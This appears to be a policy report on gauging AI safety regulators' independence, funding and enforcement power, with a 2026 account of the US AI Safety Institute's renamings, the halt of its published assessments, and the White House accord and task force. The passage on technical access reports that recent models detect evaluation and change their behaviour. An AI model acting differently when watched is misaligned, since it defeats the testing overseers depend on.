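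The body would announce a 20 percent budget increase. Prices have risen by 5 percent, so the new budget buys what 12 ÷ 1.05 = 11.43 million bought before, a real increase of about 14 percent. But the number of companies has doubled, so the real budget per company has fallen from 2.5 million to 1.43 million, or by about 43 percent. The body would need 21 million to keep the real budget per company at its old level.

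This overstates the loss if some costs don't grow with the number of companies. For example, a body can develop a test once and use it on every developer. Suppose that 6 million of the original budget, again an invented figure, is spent on shared tools and that their real cost stays the same. The rest of the budget then falls from 1 million per company to about 0.68 million, a drop of 32 percent. Funding per company still falls, but the size of the drop depends on how the budget is split between shared and per-company costs, which governments seldom publish. Specialists' salaries may also rise faster than general prices, which would make the drop larger.

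Staff numbers also need scrutiny. Transferred staff add no capacity if they keep doing their old jobs, and many administrators cannot replace a few people who know how to test a model. Job advertisements and the names on technical reports are often better evidence of capacity than the total number of staff.

A regulator's source of funding appears to be a weak sign of its formal independence, though people often assume that an agency funded by industry fees is freer from ministers. Hanretty and Koop estimated how much each legal feature indicates about an agency's overall formal independence. The source of funding had a weight of 0.13, compared with 1.52 for the rule on whether the agency's head may hold other public offices.

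Technical access varies even more than money does. Black-box access lets testers send inputs to a model and see its outputs, as an ordinary user can. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings. Ortega wants the agency investigating an incident to have extensive black-box access, some white-box access, and the relevant documents and test results. He thinks white-box access would speed up the black-box work, though he doesn't expect it to explain a model's decisions reliably, since current methods can't.

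An outsider needs to know which version of a model the testers got, how long they had before release, and whether the company could have refused. Even compulsory access has limits. Rost points out that recent models can detect when somebody is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, a problem that access to the model's internal parameters and training logs does not solve. A right to test a model is still a real gain in power, but testers may learn less from it than lawmakers hoped.

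### The head of the body and its reports

A minister who can dismiss the head of a body at will may be able to discourage it from using its powers just by threatening dismissal, without changing the powers themselves. Gilardi's scoring gives a rough guide to a head's legal protections. A term of more than eight years gets full marks, a four-year term gets 0.40, and no fixed term gets zero. Dismissal at the appointer's discretion also gets zero, while dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy gets 0.67. A non-renewable term scores higher than a renewable one, presumably because a head who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the government.

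The examples in Hanretty and Koop suggest that reappointment deserves more attention than dismissal. They found relatively few clear dismissals among the heads of European regulators, since most who were in trouble resigned first. The largest group of political departures, which a search for dismissals would miss, came from governments choosing not to reappoint someone. In Portugal, for example, the government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus as chairman of the competition authority after he quarrelled with ministers over his measures against former state-owned utilities.

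Legal protection can also make appointments more partisan. *Between Politicization and Independence* examined top appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. People with ties to a governing party were much more likely to be appointed when an agency had more formal independence, probably because a government that will soon lose control of an agency has more reason to choose a sympathetic head. But high independence also protected heads with ties to the opposition from early removal. A new rule against dismissal is therefore a gain, though it may at first protect the government's own candidate.

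Freedom to publish matters most to bodies with few other powers. In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, Datla and Revesz list protection from removal and an agency's authority over its budget and its communication with Congress among the signs of independence. An agency that needs White House permission to speak to legislators has less room to criticise the administration.

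Legal requirements don't cover everything a regulator does. Risk & Regulation's *Are regulators the new men in black?* explains that an OECD dataset on regulators records these requirements and so misses established practices, such as publishing forward-looking plans that no law requires. Voluntary publishing is useful but easy to stop. The best evidence of real power is that the body has published a report that embarrassed a company or minister, particularly if its head kept the job afterwards.

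### Does formal independence predict actual independence?

An agency's formal independence is the protection from politicians written into its statute, while its actual independence is how far it makes daily decisions without their interference. Researchers have tested whether formal independence leads to actual independence among European regulators, with mixed results.

Gilardi's index has been the usual measure of formal independence. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, first applied it to 33 regulators in seven countries. The 2005 version covered 17 countries and seven sectors, including telecommunications, food safety and the environment. About a fifth of the regulators scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself. Utility regulators scored on average about twice as high as those for food, medicines and the environment.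 Gilardi attributes this to governments using independence to reassure investors, who fear that a minister will change the rules after they have built a power station. If he is right, bodies that protect the public from AI may get less independence than economic regulators, because governments have less need to reassure investors through them.

The data came from questionnaires about what the statutes contain, so they cannot show whether politicians respected those statutes. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared the formal independence of 16 West European agencies with their independence in practice. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which rates how fully each case has a feature and then tests whether one feature regularly comes with another. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

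*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how Maggetti measured regulators' actual independence from politicians, using indicators that include how often people move between the agency and politics, how often the two sides are in contact, how much politicians influence the agency's budget and internal organisation, and how partisan the appointments are. Similar indicators measure independence from the regulated companies. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent from politicians than expected from their statutes, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications regulator were less independent than expected.

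The chapter also fits a line through the 16 agencies. Moving from no formal independence to full formal independence predicts a rise of 0.37 in actual independence, with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence accounts for only 5 percent of the variation. With so few agencies and such an uncertain estimate, the result is compatible with anything from no relationship to quite a strong one.

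Hanretty and Koop studied a larger sample, the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in seventeen countries, and used turnover as a sign of political interference. They measured how long heads stayed in office and the percentage of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of head. They combined the two measures and tested whether formal independence predicted the result, allowing for other differences between countries.

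Agencies with more formal independence were modestly more independent in practice. A typical difference in formal independence (one standard deviation) went with a difference of about 0.2 in actual independence, on a scale where the typical difference between agencies is about 0.8. The strength of the country's rule of law mattered considerably more. To make its financial markets regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have needed both Norway's rule of law and a statute among the three most protective in the sample.

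This result calls for caution. In Hanretty and Koop's data, the simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, which is almost zero. The relationship appeared after the statistical model controlled for the rule of law and the number of veto players, meaning the parties and institutions whose agreement a government needs before it can act. Controlling for such differences is sensible, because a strict statute may do little where officials often ignore the law, but the finding then depends on the model being right. When Hanretty and Koop counted changes of head within nine or twelve months instead of six, the results were similar, but the effect of formal independence fell just short of even a weak test of statistical significance.

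The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maggetti looked for exceptions, and a few well-protected agencies that give in to politicians are enough to show that legal protection isn't sufficient. Hanretty and Koop estimated an average, which can be positive despite many exceptions. The studies also measured different things, since an agency head can stay in office for years while taking regular calls from the minister. Together, they suggest that a stronger statute makes independence slightly more likely but doesn't guarantee it for any particular agency. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, add that European politicians have politicised independent regulators after giving them significant powers, so an early assessment of a regulator's independence can go out of date.

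Independence also doesn't guarantee effective enforcement. Hanretty and Koop describe a chain from statute to actual independence, then to the agency's decisions, then to results, but their study tests only the first link. EUROPP's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) warns against assuming that the later links hold, though it calls its own evidence inconclusive. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which before the financial crisis was independent both formally and in practice, employed more than 2,500 people and had important powers. It would have passed most of the test in the table, but it failed to prevent the crisis.

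### Why few fines can mean two things

Fines are easy to count, but the yearly total is hard to interpret because it depends on how many times companies broke the rules, what share of those breaches the regulator discovered, and what share of the discoveries ended in a fine. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies break one regulator's rules twice, and it discovers and fines both breaches. Companies break a second regulator's rules a hundred times, and it discovers ten breaches and fines two. Both regulators report two fines, though the second is failing.

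Hanretty and Koop faced a similar problem when they studied agency chief executives. A head who stays for many years may be independent, or may be so obedient that no minister wants a replacement. They assumed that long tenure meant independence, then checked the longest-serving heads, who were most likely to prove them wrong. Of the 26 who had served twelve years or more, 18 worked at agencies where no change of government had quickly led to a change of head. The biographies of the other eight didn't suggest obedience either. The longest-serving head, Valfrid Paulsson of Sweden's environmental agency, had successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river.

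A low number of fines also needs to be checked against the steps that come before a fine. If companies are complying, the regulator should still be sending requests and inspecting, but finding mostly small problems that companies fix after the first letter. When a company does resist, an order follows fairly soon. An inactive regulator carries out few inspections, leaves old cases open and repeatedly warns the same companies. The American offshore safety bureau rarely followed up its citations with fines, and its record looks much more like that of an inactive regulator.

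Breaches that other people discover are especially useful because they give outsiders a rough idea of the share that the regulator misses, which a list of fines can't provide. Suppose that journalists and researchers uncover 20 breaches. If the regulator already knew about 18 of them, it is probably catching most breaches, whereas if it knew about only two, it is probably missing most. The estimate is rough because well-hidden breaches escape everyone and the regulator may have got its information from the same journalists.

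A further difficulty is that AI regulators supervise very few frontier developers. Even an active regulator could easily go a year or two without issuing a fine, because a handful of companies may commit few serious breaches and investigations take time. Early evidence therefore has to come mainly from the regulator's requests and orders, especially from what happens the first time a company refuses one.

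### How likely does a fine have to be?

How well a fine deters a company depends partly on how likely the company is to pay it. In an invented example, a company would gain 50 million from breaking a rule and faces a fine of 600 million. If *p* is the chance of having to pay, the average cost of breaking the rule is *p* × 600 million. The fine deters the company only if this is more than 50 million, so *p* must be greater than 50 ÷ 600, which is one breach in twelve, or about 8.3 percent.

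To penalize a company, the regulator has to succeed several times in a row. If it has a 30 percent chance of discovering the breach, a 50 percent chance of deciding to pursue it and a 50 percent chance of winning the appeal, the overall chance of a penalty is only 7.5 percent. On these figures, the company still does better by breaking the rule.

The size of the fine is also uncertain. The statutory maximum is often far more than a company would pay for an ordinary breach. If the company expects a fine of 100 million instead of 600 million, the necessary chance of a fine rises from 8.3 to 50 percent. Delay also helps the company. If it discounts future money by 10 percent a year, a fine of 600 million due in five years is worth about 373 million today. The necessary chance is then 13.4 percent.

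Some gains are too large for a fine to outweigh. If releasing a model early would earn a company 700 million, a fine of 600 million would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. The US offshore regulator's fines had this weakness at the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill. In such cases, only the power to order the company to stop gives it a strong financial reason to obey.

The calculation leaves out many other influences on compliance. Executives may fear bad publicity, the loss of customers or personal liability. Some obey the law because it is the law, and others may misjudge their chances of being fined. The calculation is still a useful check on a reform that raises the maximum fine, because a higher maximum does little if the chance of paying is close to zero. In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it, but doubling the chance usually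 requires more investigators.

### When companies follow the rules and nothing gets safer

The last sign, a change in how companies behave, comes closest to what the public wants from a safety body, but it is also the hardest to trace to a cause. A company that delays a model may be responding to a regulator, or it may have found a fault or run short of computing power. If the company releases the model on time in one country but holds it back in another with a stronger law, the law is a likely explanation. A written order followed by a specific change is even better evidence.

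But conduct can change in ways that do little for safety. Meyer and Rowan wrote about organisations that adopt a policy and don't follow it. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that a different gap, which they call means–ends decoupling, has become more common and has greater consequences. Growing demands for accountability and transparency put organisations under pressure to do what their policies require, so they may follow a policy faithfully even though its connection to the goal is weak or unknown.

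For example, a developer might have to run a set of safety tests before each release and file the results. It runs every test on time and files a complete report. If the tests can't detect the dangerous behaviour, the model is no safer, but the regulator's records show perfect compliance. An auditor looking for the older kind of decoupling would find nothing wrong, because the company is doing what it promised.

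Bromley and Powell expect organisations to build more complicated internal structures for monitoring and evaluating their work when nobody can see clearly whether their practices serve their goals. They also expect these organisations to keep reforming themselves and often to divert resources from their main goals. At an AI company, this could mean safety researchers spending their time on reports instead of safeguards. The argument also suggests that governments keep reorganising safety bodies partly because there is always a case for trying a new arrangement if nobody can tell whether the current one works. The paper reviews existing research, so it explains how this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

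Outsiders can check whether the required work ever affects a decision. If test results have delayed a release or forced a company to add a safeguard, that is good evidence that the rule has an effect. A long series of tests that never changed anything is a reason for suspicion, although a run of safe models would produce the same record. Later incidents can help distinguish a weak rule from a run of safe models, particularly if a model passes every required test and then causes the harm those tests were meant to catch.

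## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed twice?

The US centre has never been able to compel an AI company to do anything, and neither renaming changed that. Its independence and published work did change, but mostly between the two renamings. In the spring and summer of 2026, while it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it lost a director after four days and then had to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

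| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Legal basis | Executive decision, no statute | Executive decision, no statute | Executive decision, no statute |
| Main work | Assessing and reducing the risks of advanced AI | Testing for security risks, comparing American and foreign models, opposing foreign regulation | No announced change |
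| Power to compel | None | None | None |
| Regular yearly funding | Up to $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Head | Elizabeth Kelly until February 2025 | Collin Burns for four days in April 2026, then Chris Fall | Head of NIST, as acting director |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Also Google, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026 | Still voluntary |
| Published assessments of models | Joint reports with the UK institute | Continued until the halt of June 2026 | Still halted in early November |

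### The institute under Biden

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. Congress passed no law to establish it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order had told the Commerce Department to use its power to make companies report their safety tests, but the institute had no share in that power.

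According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in March 2024 that it would concentrate on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

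NIST also set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help the institute with research and guidelines. Members joined voluntarily by signing a research agreement. The consortium has since changed its name as well, but this gave NIST no authority over its members.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Kelly left the following month. The institute survived because the order had not created it, but no statute protected it, so the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, could change it as he liked.

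### What the first renaming changed

Lutnick announced the new name, CAISI, on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* left the unit inside NIST and kept much of its work. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models, and help write guidelines and voluntary standards.

The statement contains the word "safety" only in the unit's old name. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and check adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider gain access or control). It would represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a job Nextgov described as new.

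Lutnick's remarks suggested a bigger change than this list of tasks does. After complaining of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, he said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute had never set a standard that developers had to follow, so CAISI had no limit of that kind to remove. Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised in the same statement that the centre would keep AI systems secure to national security standards.

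Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. Carson saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He took the centre's focus on testing and security flaws as a sign that the administration understood the need for both innovation and security. Critics thought the government was dropping safety. Carvao made a fairly mild version of this criticism, saying that the administration remained committed to AI standards but had moved the emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

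Both readings have some support, because they concern different parts of the mandate. Carson was right about the testing, which continued with the same two American developers and later with three more. The critics were right that the range of subjects had narrowed. Watermarking, one of Kelly's priorities, is missing from the 2025 list of tasks, much of which concerns foreign competition. That autumn, the centre published an assessment of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. The change made little difference to people worried about biological weapons, but those concerned about faked images lost an office that had taken an interest in the problem.

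The first renaming therefore came with a different mandate, but it neither added nor removed enforcement power. Carson seems to have recognised this weakness, because he asked lawmakers to make sure the centre had "sufficient resources and authority" for its work.

### More companies on the same budget

In late 2026, the Associated Press put the centre's yearly funding at $10 million, no more than the maximum Congress set for the institute in 2024. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, that $10 million would buy what about $9.4 million bought in 2024.

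The number of American developers with testing agreements rose from two to five over the same period, so the regular budget per company fell from $5 million to $2 million. Keeping the old amount per company would have required $25 million in 2026, before inflation. Budget per company is a crude measure, since the centre also spends money on foreign models.

Transformer reported that the centre was receiving a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. That brought the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million, or $3 million per company. The loan probably explains why Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the centre's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times.

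The centre's staff is small but has a good reputation. By Transformer's count, it is less than a third the size of its British counterpart's. The centre's head of AI safety in July 2026 was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The Associated Press reports departures from the centre since then but gives no number.

Testing is also becoming more laborious. Many AI systems now work as agents, carrying out a series of steps with little human help. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can get this right and still make a serious mistake on the way, so testers have to examine every step. A flat budget therefore pays for fewer tests.

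### A director for four days

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and left within the week. The Associated Press wrote that he was fired, but the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign. The Journal's unnamed sources said some officials believed that the administration's feud with Anthropic had led to his removal. Transformer also partly attributed it to hostility towards the company.

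Chris Fall then led the centre for a few months before resigning. In November 2026 it still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also running it. An acting head with another full-time job has less time for the centre and probably less reason to argue with the White House on its behalf.

No law gives the centre's director a fixed term or limits the reasons for dismissal, although the Associated Press calls the centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department". A director in that position scores zero on both counts on Gilardi's scale of formal independence. The administration therefore didn't need to weaken any legal protection to remove Burns, but his removal made the centre's dependence much more obvious, and his successors will have noticed how quickly it happened.

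The centre was also not closely involved in the important decisions. After the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, Politico named seven people who took part in the White House's first discussions. None worked at the centre, according to Transformer's summary of the report. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

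### When the reports stopped, and why

Information about the centre's work had begun to disappear before the halt. The Commerce Department announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, but the announcement was gone from its website by the afternoon of 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department did not explain the deletion. The Journal's sources later said that White House officials had told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order. The deletion makes it harder for outsiders to know what the companies have promised, though it does not cancel the agreements.

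Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It asks developers to submit their advanced models for federal testing up to 30 days before they release them to other partners (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Developers can refuse, so the order gave the government another way to request models without the power to require them.

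The Journal reported the halt the following week. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told the centre to stop while the administration put the new order into effect. NIST lists an assessment from the middle of June, so the instruction may have taken some days to apply or allowed an exception. Accounts of the halt also mention August, which is when Congress began to ask about it, according to the Associated Press. Five Senate Democrats also wrote to the administration on 3 August, but MeriTalk's account of their letter concerns restrictions on access to models.

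The halt is well established, but the explanation for it rests on the Journal's unnamed sources, because the White House gave no public reason. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's plans and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were annoyed because they believed the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. A national security memo from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, argued for preserving the centre's power and giving it more resources. OpenAI had worked with the centre since the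 Biden administration, and a company could well prefer familiar civilian testers to security officials who might delay its next model.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping some results secret. For example, a detailed report on how a model finds flaws in software could help an attacker. But the 2025 statement gave the centre the job of leading unclassified evaluations. Unclassified work isn't always fit to publish, but it is hard to see why every assessment would be too dangerous to publish.

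The timing also raises doubts about the reason the sources gave. If the halt was supposed to last until the new testing framework was ready, it should have ended in August. MeriTalk, citing Axios, reported early that month that the White House had met its deadline for the framework. Three months later, the centre still wasn't publishing. The explanation could still be true, because putting the order into effect may involve more than writing the framework. It is unclear whether the centre had resumed publication by December.

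The framework is also secret. As of August, the administration had not said what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. The refusal letter came from Cairncross's office.

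The centre kept testing models internally during the summer. Officials could presumably still use its results, but researchers, customers and voters could not. They could also no longer check whether the government was acting on those results.

### Closer to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that sometime in the autumn the administration asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account fits the October report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, though that report also relied on unnamed sources. Because the arrangement is informal, the centre's official place in the Commerce Department appears unchanged.

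Some critics are concerned about more than altered or muted findings. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security issue, which calls for secrecy and leaves decisions to the president's officials. He thinks this overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Critics of the 2025 mandate raised a similar concern about the range of subjects it covered.

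It is reasonable to expect closeness to the president to bring prominence and money, since the discussions about Mythos took place among people with access to Trump. A tester who works near those people is more likely to be heard. In July, Transformer noted reports that the centre would have a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary testing standards.

By November the expected benefits had not appeared in the budget or in the appointment of a director. The harm to the centre's independence was easier to see, because White House officials had removed one director and helped silence the centre before the new reporting arrangement began. Informal reporting gives them another way to influence its work. The centre may be less free to disagree with the government, even if it gains more influence over it.

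None of this lets the centre make demands of a company. Other officials imposed the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cut off even foreign nationals inside the United States. If the centre's advice starts to shape such decisions, companies will have good reason to take its requests seriously, but those officials could still ignore that advice.

### Executive Order 14434

The centre got its third name because of President Trump's campaign to rebrand artificial intelligence. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the campaign to July 2025, when Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial". In December he suggested "supreme intelligence", and in September 2026 he opened a poll on his social network, Truth Social, with several alternatives. Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly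 that American documents would use "super intelligence".

Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on 29 September. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. They need not change existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting, according to the full text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

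The administration justified the new name by saying that "artificial" undersells the technology. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the White House claimed in a fact sheet that the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of current systems. The Hindustan Times described the order as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cited a poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails, which a change of wording does not provide.

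The order does not change the law. A president can direct federal agencies but cannot amend an act of Congress, and this order covers only "non-statutory documents". It gives super intelligence the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which, as Counsel Stack records, comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Another clause preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. The order instructs only agencies, so private companies have no duty under it. On 8 October Trump posted that anyone who used the old term was "THE ENEMY", but, as Arnold & Porter noted, he did not identify any penalty.

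The results can look inconsistent. NIST changed its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. But the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework", a voluntary guide that kept its old name, probably because NIST issued it before the order.

One part of the order could have a legal effect later. The president's assistant for science and technology had 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump a proposed legal definition of super intelligence. In the proposal, the assistant has to assess whether that definition should modify, expand or replace the current one, and suggest matching changes to other statutes. It is unclear whether the assistant delivered it on time, and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

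Only Congress can adopt the new definition. A definition limited to the most capable systems could exempt ordinary software from laws that now apply to it, while a broader one could extend those laws to more companies. Neither would by itself give the centre any power, because no statute gives it powers that a wider definition could extend. A separate bill in Congress would write the centre into law.

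### The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, provides the clearest example of a change in name only. On 13 November 2026, the department renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office promotes the military's use of AI and is not an AI safety body, but the same order led to both its renaming and the centre's.

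The office got a new logo, web address and social media accounts. Its programmes, open requests for bids and partnerships with defence companies stayed in place, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. In its announcement, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the department promised that this work would "continue uninterrupted under the new banner". In October, the Marine Corps had told its personnel to write "Super Intelligence" but said that the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use would not change.

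Cameron Stanley, who leads the office, went further, saying that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would use super intelligence to secure military superiority. But he announced no new duty, money or authority for this. A department's promise on the day of a renaming strongly suggests that the renaming was not meant to change the office's work, though it is weak evidence about what will happen a year later.

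A less publicised reform in August 2025 had changed more. The office kept its name but stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-highest official, and began reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. Senior leaders and technical staff had also been leaving since the start of Trump's second term. A defence official told MeriTalk that the office would continue to carry out all its statutory responsibilities. The Pentagon could move the office down a level on its own, but it would need Congress to remove those responsibilities.

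## Do the White House accord, the new task force or the bills in Congress add federal power?

By early December 2026 the White House accord, the new task force and the federal testing framework had given the government no new power over AI companies. A developer can ignore all three without breaking a law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can force companies to hand over documents, but it had that power long before frontier models existed. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which would go further than the other proposals there by letting the Commerce Secretary stop a dangerous model.

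### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the one-page text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Both report to an independent committee of the board.

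The accord calls the auditor "independent", but it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore apparently choose and pay its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but securities law requires those audits and regulators can punish the auditors for bad work. The accord has no equivalent requirement or penalty. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the published clauses don't require anyone to share them with the government or the public.

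The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that lies about keeping its promises could face a claim for deceptive practices, but under laws that predate the accord. The wording would also make a breach hard to prove, since people can disagree about whether a company's controls are "robust".

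The White House later added dates. Members of its AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they will put their controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

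The dates improve the accord because outsiders can check whether companies meet some of them. A company that cannot name its auditor in January will have missed a deadline it agreed to, but it will not owe a fine, and the government will have no more right to see its models than before. The dates also suggest that some signatories had not hired an auditor two months after promising to work with one.

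President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The new accord is more specific about audits and boards than those commitments, but it says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

An agreement not backed by a statute can also create legal problems for the companies that follow it. The signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards together, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A law requiring the same safety measures of every large developer would presumably reduce this risk, because the companies would no longer need to agree on them privately.

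### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The outside participants include the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice.

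The task force is part of the White House, so it takes its instructions from the president. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Until then, the task force is supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

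The task force's charter limits what its report is likely to propose. Hindustan Times says the task force will review how the government learns about hacks, breaches and other incidents, and recommend improvements "under existing authorities". Officials told the Journal that it would leave industry primarily responsible for managing AI risks. Clayton expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue", as in other industries.

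Clayton's current job is to coordinate intelligence agencies, which gives him no authority to regulate AI developers. He has enforcement experience from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. But those powers came from securities law and stayed with the commission when he left.

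Some members of the force run agencies with considerable power, and coordination could help them use it. Baker Botts reports that the force first met at the end of October and is considering whether AI companies can be held accountable under existing liability laws. A decision to enforce an existing law against a developer would matter more than the force's title. The charter allows the force to continue beyond 120 days or pass its work to an agency, but that agency would have only the powers Congress had already given it.

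### A testing framework nobody outside can read

The White House does not appear to have published the voluntary testing framework that followed the June executive order. It finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump in September to release the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the consumer group Public Citizen. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for national security.

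The signatories gave a practical reason as well as a democratic one. If only the largest AI companies see the framework, they can prepare for it and influence it, while smaller developers and those who release their models openly cannot. The signatories feared this could entrench the largest companies' products. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write rules for the same models without knowing what the administration had decided.

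The secrecy makes it harder to judge how voluntary the framework is. On paper, a developer can refuse to take part, but officials could respond by withholding government contracts or looking more closely at the company's exports. The Commerce Department had already used export controls against two Anthropic models. The coalition wrote that the framework holds the power "to deny or restrict access for the general public". There is no public evidence that the government has used the framework this way. If it did, companies would face real pressure, though from powers that existed before the framework.

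### What the FTC can already do

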